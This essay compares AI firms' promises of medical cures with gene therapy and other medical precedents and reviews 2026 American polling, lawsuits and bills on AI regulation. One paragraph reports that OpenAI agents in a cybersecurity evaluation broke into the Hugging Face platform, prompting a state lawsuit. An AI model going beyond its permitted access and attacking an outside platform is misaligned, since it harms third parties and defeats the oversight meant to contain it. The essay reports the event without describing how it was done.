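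Better drug design also depends on trials. Researchers train most AI systems for drug development on test-tube and animal data, which often fail to predict what happens in people, and only trials can supply the missing human data. Teslo proposes making small, early trials easier to start, as Australia does. Most of them need only an ethics committee's approval and a notification to the regulator there, and industry leaders told her that sites begin treating patients about twice as fast as in the United States. The newsletter Transformer argues more broadly that scientists need instruments, institutions and real-world data to turn intelligence into cures.

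Amodei acknowledged in his essay that work on a cancer cure might have an "irreducible minimum" duration, but he argued that AI would eventually help people find ways around such limits, for instance by improving the trial system. The dispute is about whether that can happen by 2036. Fiona Marshall, head of biomedical research at the drug company Novartis, thinks AI could eventually take five years off the average discovery stage, but that nothing can replace safety trials in people. Anthropic's founders say their technology can cut the time needed to write trial reports "from months to minutes", which would save months at the end of a process that often lasts ten years.

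### Where the medical comparison fits and where it fails

The people making AI claims have much the same incentives as gene therapists had in the 1990s. Amodei made his boldest claim while selling shares. Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI May Back Firms Using AI for Drug Discovery* (2026) reports that Altman said in February that OpenAI might pay for a drug firm's use of its models and take a royalty on the discoveries, though it had no such arrangement then.

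Family illness may motivate the promises as much as money does. On 19 November, the morning of Anthropic's $81 billion stock market debut, Amodei spoke of his father, for whom a medical breakthrough had come too late (Singh (2026), in *At Anthropic's $81 Billion Nasdaq Debut, Dario Amodei Spoke About His Father*). There is no reason to doubt his sincerity, and DeSilva's mother and the patients' groups who pushed for pig organ transplants were sincere too. Patients who hear these forecasts may become less careful about their current treatment, as Orkin and Motulsky's panel feared.

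Responses to the investor video also fit Brown and Michael's finding that the people closest to the laboratory had the most doubts about xenotransplantation. Marcus (2026) collected many of these responses in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back*. Dave Ricks, who runs the drug company Eli Lilly, thought progress would be "steady and incremental" because so much of biology remains unknown and proving that treatments work in patients takes so long. The cardiologist Eric Topol, who is very optimistic about AI in health care, called the objective unattainable. Marcus is a long-standing critic of AI companies and chose which responses to include, but Ricks and Topol have no record of hostility to AI.

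Several of the critics likened Amodei to Elizabeth Holmes, and Marcus did so in his title. The comparison is weak on one important point. Holmes went to prison for deceiving investors about what her machine could already do, whereas Amodei was forecasting what AI will do, and it is public information that few AI-designed drugs have reached late trials. Still, his forecast probably goes far beyond the evidence by the standards of the 1995 panel.

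AI differs from gene therapy most in its recent record. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that the public and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate predictions) had been much too cautious, and AI experts somewhat too cautious. Even Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that models would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94 per cent by September. By contrast, five years after the first gene therapy trial, Orkin and Motulsky's panel found no protocol with proven benefit.

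Doctors who call Amodei's date impossible should therefore consider that they may have underestimated AI, as nearly everyone has. But their objection is about how long trials take and how diseases develop, which they have watched for decades. Todd's scores cover what models can do and what companies earn, but not cures. He also found that company leaders, unlike other forecasters, had been slightly too optimistic.

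Another difference is that people can try AI for themselves. The public could not test a viral vector, but anyone can ask a chatbot to translate a letter and see whether the result makes sense. Users' experience should limit how far companies can exaggerate everyday uses and should keep customers coming back even if the medical promises fail. That experience gives little protection in medicine. Most Theranos customers could not tell a wrong test result from a right one, and someone who asks a chatbot about a lump is in much the same position.

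### Who can police the claims

American law punishes false statements about a product more effectively than exaggerated forecasts. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive advertising and expects companies to have evidence for factual claims when they make them. In February 2025 it finalised an order requiring DoNotPay to pay $193,000 for advertising a "robot lawyer" without checking whether it performed as well as a human one. That April it acted against Workado, which advertised its software for detecting AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate, although it scored 53 per cent in a test. The agency has since become more lenient. In December 2025 it cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing service that could produce fake customer reviews, partly because it thought the order burdened innovation.

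States enforce their own consumer laws, and on 14 October 2026 eight attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users. The case also concerns harm that users say they suffered. A state would find it much harder to sue over a promised cure that is merely late, because no customer has bought it.

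Investors have more direct protection. In January 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that Presto Automation had misled them about an AI system for taking restaurant orders, most of which still needed human help. In April the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. He had raised more than $42 million by saying that AI completed customers' purchases, but the authorities alleged that workers in the Philippines completed them by hand.

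Amodei's forecast falls under a different part of securities law. In 1995 Congress protected many corporate forecasts from private lawsuits, but not those made in a company's initial public offering, so the investor video is not protected. An investor who sued would still have to show that an opinion was misleading, because Amodei said "I think". Under a 2015 Supreme Court ruling, an opinion can be misleading if the speaker does not hold it or leaves out important facts about its basis. Amodei has published similar views since 2024, so it would be hard to argue that he does not hold them. A plaintiff would probably have to argue that he should have told investors more about trials.

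The FDA regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. In July 2025 it warned the company Whoop for selling a wristband that estimated blood pressure without authorisation. In January 2026 it relaxed its guidance so that some such wearables can count as wellness products. Regulation depends largely on what a maker says its product is for, so a careful disclaimer can keep a product outside the FDA's rules for medical devices. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health that month with a notice that it was not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

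The rules for experimental drugs are much stricter. A company may not promote a drug as safe or effective while the drug is in trials. If Isomorphic's first cancer drug enters trials, this rule will limit what the company can say about that drug, but Hassabis will still be able to talk about solving all disease.

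## What the medical record predicts for support of AI safety rules

Most Americans already want stricter rules for AI, although no company's promise of a cure is yet overdue. The share who said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69 per cent in April 2025 to 74 per cent in March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). Gene therapists faced demands for new rules after Jesse Gelsinger died, but people began to demand AI rules before any comparable scandal. The medical record is therefore of little help in predicting how support for AI rules begins. It is more useful for judging whether that support will last and lead to laws.

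### What people tell pollsters

In late September 2026 the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 American adults about AI. Sixty-four per cent thought it was developing too fast, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). More Americans want to slow AI development than stop it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered four options that month, and 47 per cent chose slowing down, while 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI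 harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it.

These worries grew in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when millions of people first tried such a system, rather than in response to a failure. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked since 2021 whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent the following summer, and was 52 per cent again in June 2026.

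Support for rules depends on how the question is worded, as it did in the polls on gene therapy. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) put eight versions of the question to the same 1,007 likely voters, and support for federal oversight ranged from 59 to 78 per cent. The institute argues for AI regulation, but it paired several proposals with an objection. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports higher figures, partly because respondents could choose only from two answers in favour and two against, so anyone without an opinion had to pick a side.

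| Pollster, 2026 | People asked | What they had to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, June | 1,690 adults | Independent review of the most powerful systems before release | 89% for, 11% against |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Adults nationwide | Independent safety standards for AI companies, even if they slow development | 86% for, 9% against |
| AI Policy Institute, June | 1,007 likely voters | Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% |
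| AI Policy Institute, June | The same voters | National-security testing of the most capable models | 59% for, 23% against |

Other surveys found support for regulating AI in general. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults in the summer of 2026, 68 per cent said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, as did 63 per cent of heavy AI users. In a Johns Hopkins University poll of more than 2,000 people in April and May, daily users and people with a positive view of AI also wanted regulation. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, a survey of 5,154 adults in July, found that 59 per cent wanted strict regulation because of AI's potential risks, while 25 per cent preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation.

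Polls disagree about whether older or younger people are more worried about AI. The AI Policy Institute found that 41 per cent of voters under 35 were concerned, compared with 73 per cent of those aged 65 and over. In the Annenberg survey, 47 per cent of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 30 per cent of the oldest adults. The institute recruited its voters from opt-in web panels, which tend to attract careless respondents, many of whom claim to be young. Its results for all voters are therefore probably more reliable than its results by age.

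For The Health Foundation's *The public’s views on the regulation of AI in health care* (2026), the polling company Ipsos brought together 78 people in York, Milton Keynes and Cardiff to discuss the subject at length. According to Ipsos' *New research finds accuracy and oversight are public's top priorities* (2026), the participants put accuracy first and generally expected an AI tool to be at least as good as the relevant clinician. They valued speed for cutting waiting times, but only once accuracy and human oversight were assured. The group was too small to yield percentages, but its members had time to consider what patients would lose under strict rules and still wanted them.

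### Does distrust create the demand?

In the September Quinnipiac poll, 24 per cent of Americans had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies and 74 per cent had little or none. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27 per cent trust businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31 per cent in 2025. Among adults under 30, the figure fell from 30 to 20 per cent. Wilkins (2026), in *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately*, describes a survey by CNBC and Generation Lab of more than 1,000 people aged 18 to 34. The survey covered nine technology executives, and a majority of respondents distrusted each of them on AI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was the most trusted, at 35 per cent. Some respondents may never have heard of the executives they said they did not trust.

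*Regulation and Distrust* (2010), by Philippe Aghion, Yann Algan, Pierre Cahuc and Andrei Shleifer, offers a theory of why such distrust might lead to regulation. In the model, some people in business behave decently and others harm their neighbours, for example by polluting or selling bad goods. Citizens who expect to meet many of the harmful ones want the government to restrict business. But the officials who enforce the rules come from the same population, and some of them take bribes. People who grow up surrounded by rules and bribery have less reason to behave decently themselves, which keeps trust low and the demand for rules high. A country can therefore settle into either high trust with few rules or low trust with many rules.

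The economists found that countries with less trust had more regulation, and that people in those countries wanted more government intervention even though they knew their government was corrupt. Americans' views of AI follow a similar pattern. In a May 2026 poll of 2,064 adults, 67 per cent doubted that government policy would ensure the appropriate use of AI (CBS News, 2026), and in the AP-NORC poll, 39 per cent trusted neither party to handle AI well. Yet large majorities want rules. However, the theory is about how much people trust one another in general, and a comparison of countries cannot show what happens when people lose trust in one industry.

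In the 2023 survey behind *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, people who trusted AI companies were less inclined to support restrictions, while people who trusted the government were more inclined to support them. If these relationships hold, a scandal that discredited both companies and regulators would raise support for restrictions by reducing trust in companies, and lower it by reducing trust in government. Quinnipiac's question avoids this problem by offering "independent" standards, which people who distrust officials can also support.

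Distrust of AI leaders cannot account for all of the demand for rules. Even if all of the 74 per cent who distrust the leaders backed independent standards, the other 12 points of the 86 per cent in favour would have to come from the 24 per cent who trust the leaders and the 2 per cent who gave no opinion. At least four in ten of those who trust the leaders must therefore want the standards too. The Rutgers survey supports this. Between late 2024 and the summer of 2026, the share of Democrats who were confident that AI would act in the public interest fell from 56 to 44 per cent, while the share of Republicans rose from 45 to 56 per cent. Yet support for strict regulation was similar in both parties in 2026, at 62 per cent of Democrats and 57 per cent of Republicans.

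None of these surveys shows whether distrust of AI developers leads people to support regulation or the reverse. Someone who dislikes large companies may both distrust AI developers and want them regulated, without either opinion causing the other. An experiment could test whether distrust increases support for regulation by telling a random half of the respondents about a company that hid a safety failure, then asking all of them about rules.

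### If the benefits arrive

Good news about AI would probably reduce public demand for regulation by less than AI companies might hope. In the spring of 2026, 22 per cent of Americans expected AI's effect on the country to be very negative, and 83 per cent of them thought the government had done too little to regulate it, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026). Among the 7 per cent who expected a very positive effect, 43 per cent agreed. If a run of cures turned every strong pessimist into a strong optimist with the optimists' views on regulation, the share of Americans wanting more regulation would fall by about nine points, from 65 to 57 per cent, which is still a majority.

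Actual changes of mind would be smaller and might not last. Scribner (2026), in *5 ways AI is winning over the skeptics*, reports a Morning Consult poll in which 1,522 adults read 65 real examples of useful AI. One was a Mayo Clinic tool that spotted pancreatic cancer on scans up to three years before diagnosis. Trust in AI rose from 41 to 55 per cent. The respondents had just read only success stories, so the full 14-point rise probably would not last through a week of ordinary news.

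Officials are more likely than the public to become less cautious, as the NIH did when it ended its public reviews of gene therapy trials. AI companies that had produced real cures could argue that AI's risks had likewise become familiar, and the patients they had cured would be persuasive allies. Patients hoping for unproven stem cell treatments have already helped to weaken protections in several states.

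A similar loosening for AI is likely but far from certain, because the end of the NIH reviews is only one example.

### If the benefits disappoint but nobody is hurt

Medical fields have suffered little damage when promised cures were late. Most Americans continued to support gene therapy and stem cell research, and Californians approved more stem cell bonds in 2020, though by a smaller margin than before. No government responded to a late cure by restricting what scientists could promise. If heart disease is still common in 2036, that alone will probably not lead to new AI rules.

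Public opinion is harder to predict, because AI starts from a worse position than gene therapy did. The Annenberg surveys asked about AI's likely effect in 13 areas, and medical research was the only one where optimists outnumbered pessimists, by 57 to 16 per cent. For jobs, pessimists led by 58 to 12 per cent. People let down by gene therapy had usually lost nothing else because of it. An American who lost a job to AI and then saw the promised cures delayed would have two grievances, and the delay would remove the best reason to tolerate the job loss.

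In the May poll, 71 per cent thought AI companies were trying to encourage AI's use for scientific and medical advances, and 78 per cent thought they were trying to give themselves more power. CBS News reported a margin of error of 2.7 points, so the difference is real, though not large. Most people evidently believe both. If the cures are late, that will weaken the belief about medical advances but leave the belief about power intact.

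Disappointment could also weaken support for safety rules. Forecasts of cures and forecasts of catastrophe both depend on AI becoming extremely capable, so people who conclude that companies exaggerated its powers may decide that the dangers were exaggerated too. That would be a mistake if the cures were late only because clinical trials take years, since AI could become as powerful as its makers expect while the trials are still running.

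### If there is serious harm and somebody hid it

The medical record is most consistent on support for safety rules. Regulators overhauled their rules after Gelsinger's death exposed concealment, but not after the French leukaemias, which doctors reported openly. An AI disaster that exposed concealment would very probably bring quick action from any authority that already had the power to act. A new law would be less certain, since the bills that Gelsinger's father supported stalled in Congress.

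In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the *Los Angeles Times* reported. Eight other states had sued a month earlier, but over harm to ChatGPT's users. The courts have not yet ruled on California's claim. So far the response fits the medical pattern, with state lawyers using existing laws while Congress debated new ones.

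The break-in does not seem to have changed how people expect AI to affect them. In September, 53 per cent of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, which Quinnipiac described as little changed since March. But this question is a poor test of the break-in's effect on opinion, because an attack on a technical platform had no visible effect on most people's daily lives.

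A worse incident might not raise overall support much either, since few people are left to persuade when 86 per cent already support a rule. The effect would have to appear in how strongly people feel and whether they vote on the issue. Support has more room to strengthen on Verasight's question about making companies disclose their safety tests, which 55 per cent supported strongly and another 34 per cent supported less strongly.

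### If the predicted catastrophe does not come

Safety advocates can overpromise too. In the September Quinnipiac poll, 73 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. If ten years pass without a disaster, some of them will probably feel misled.

Biologists went through something similar starting in 1974, when a group led by Paul Berg called for a pause in certain gene-splicing experiments that they feared might create dangerous microbes. The NIH issued strict safety guidelines in 1976. Congress considered more than a dozen bills the next year, but biologists lobbied against them and none passed. No disaster came, and the NIH gradually relaxed its guidelines. James Watson, who had signed the call for a pause, came to regard it as a mistake. Yet the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC), which the NIH had set up in response to the same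 fears, still existed when gene therapy began, and its public meetings proved valuable in dealing with a danger that nobody had in mind in 1974.

In 1976, American health officials feared a swine flu pandemic and vaccinated more than 40 million people, but the pandemic never arrived. Some of those vaccinated developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder that can cause paralysis, and the government stopped the campaign that December. The head of the Centers for Disease Control lost his job. A false alarm seems to do the most damage when the precaution itself hurts people. For AI, that precaution might be a safety rule that visibly delays a useful treatment.

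These two cases are old, and neither has polls good enough to show what happened to trust, so they support only a weak prediction. A warning is also hard to prove wrong. If strict rules come into force and no disaster follows, the same evidence will fit both the advocates' claim that the rules worked and their opponents' claim that the danger was imaginary. Advocates who give no date for a disaster avoid being proved wrong, as supporters of stem cell research did when they spoke of "hope", but the public then can't learn whether they were right.

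Support for rules would probably survive a false alarm because much of it comes from other worries. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52 per cent were more worried about people using AI to do harm, and 33 per cent about AI acting on its own. Annenberg found that 69 per cent expected AI to harm privacy and 61 per cent children's safety online. A duty to report incidents would help against all of these, so a rule justified only by the risk of extinction would be more likely to lose support after a false alarm.

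### Popular rules that are not yet law

Members of Congress had made three major proposals on advanced AI by 4 December 2026, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of AI models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, in the newsletter Transformer. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, much as the FDA approves drugs. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause.

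One obstacle is the White House, where President Trump has opposed slowing AI down because he fears that China would gain an advantage, as Ortutay and Sanders report, although 67 per cent of Americans disapprove of his handling of AI. The parties' voters also agree too much about AI regulation for either party to gain from it easily. In the Annenberg survey, 24 per cent said Kamala Harris would have regulated AI about as well as Trump, the largest such share for any of the eight policies. In a May poll of 1,002 registered voters, Fox News (2026) found broad agreement that AI needs regulation, but voters split 51 to 49 per cent over whether the United States should coordinate with other countries or act independently. Politicians also cannot tell from polls that ask about one issue at a time whether that issue will decide anyone's vote.

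States have moved faster. A California law in force since January 2026 requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, and protects employees who raise concerns. The governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, after several AI companies opposed it. In December 2025, New York's governor signed a law similar to California's.

Many in the industry would prefer one national law that overrides state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI rules from a budget bill, and that December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill, circulated by Anthropic, that would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said that wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to The Next Web. None of the three proposals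 in Congress would override stronger state laws.

Most voters would let states regulate AI, at least for now. The AI Policy Institute found that 50 per cent would let them do so until Congress acts and another 20 per cent indefinitely, while 16 per cent would bar them. But most people seem to regard state law as a stopgap. In the Annenberg survey, 52 per cent wanted the federal government to take the lead and 15 per cent wanted the states to.

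The dispute over laboratory tests suggests that a stopgap can last a long time. Congress had argued over the tests for well over a decade when a court struck down the FDA's rule. AI laws also risk a stalemate in Congress and a legal challenge from companies that can afford the best lawyers.

### Where AI differs from medicine

The FDA existed before gene therapy did, and it could put a trial on clinical hold the day it learned of a death. No American agency licenses general-purpose AI models. This difference affects public opinion as well as enforcement, because a clinical hold gives people an option between continuing research and banning it. When the AI Policy Institute offered voters only a temporary ban on more powerful AI or no regulation at all, they chose the ban by 63 to 17 per cent. Offered mandatory standards instead of a ban, they chose standards by 66 to 21. Opposition to AI may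 therefore look more absolute than it is while there is no regulator that people could trust to enforce such standards. Voters do seem comfortable with the medical model, since 68 per cent preferred formal review, "like new drugs", to lighter oversight.

Consent also separates AI from the medical cases. Gelsinger signed a form, and Theranos's customers chose to buy its tests. Most of the remedies that followed Gelsinger's death were meant to make volunteers better informed, but the patients of a hospital whose computers fail in an AI-assisted attack never volunteered. Nor could they have avoided the risk by opting out, as people can with a trial. AI rules may therefore draw support from a broader public than medical rules did. Data centres already raise a similar problem to some extent, because residents live beside them whether or not those residents use AI. Opposition to building new ones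 locally rose from 49 to 61 per cent between the two Annenberg surveys of 2026, while opinion on regulation hardly changed.

AI developers also warn the public about their own products. Ortutay and Sanders report that by September 2026 company leaders were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. Gene therapists seldom spoke that way about their trials. The warnings have not made the speakers more trusted, at least among the young. The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) reports that more than three-quarters of the young adults in the CNBC survey distrusted Amodei on AI, a larger share than distrusted Altman. Listeners may take such warnings for advertising because they imply that the product is powerful.

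Warnings could still matter a great deal after a disaster. The Pennsylvania team could say, probably truthfully, that Gelsinger's reaction had surprised them. An AI company that has spent years describing a particular danger will find it hard to argue in court that nobody could have foreseen it.
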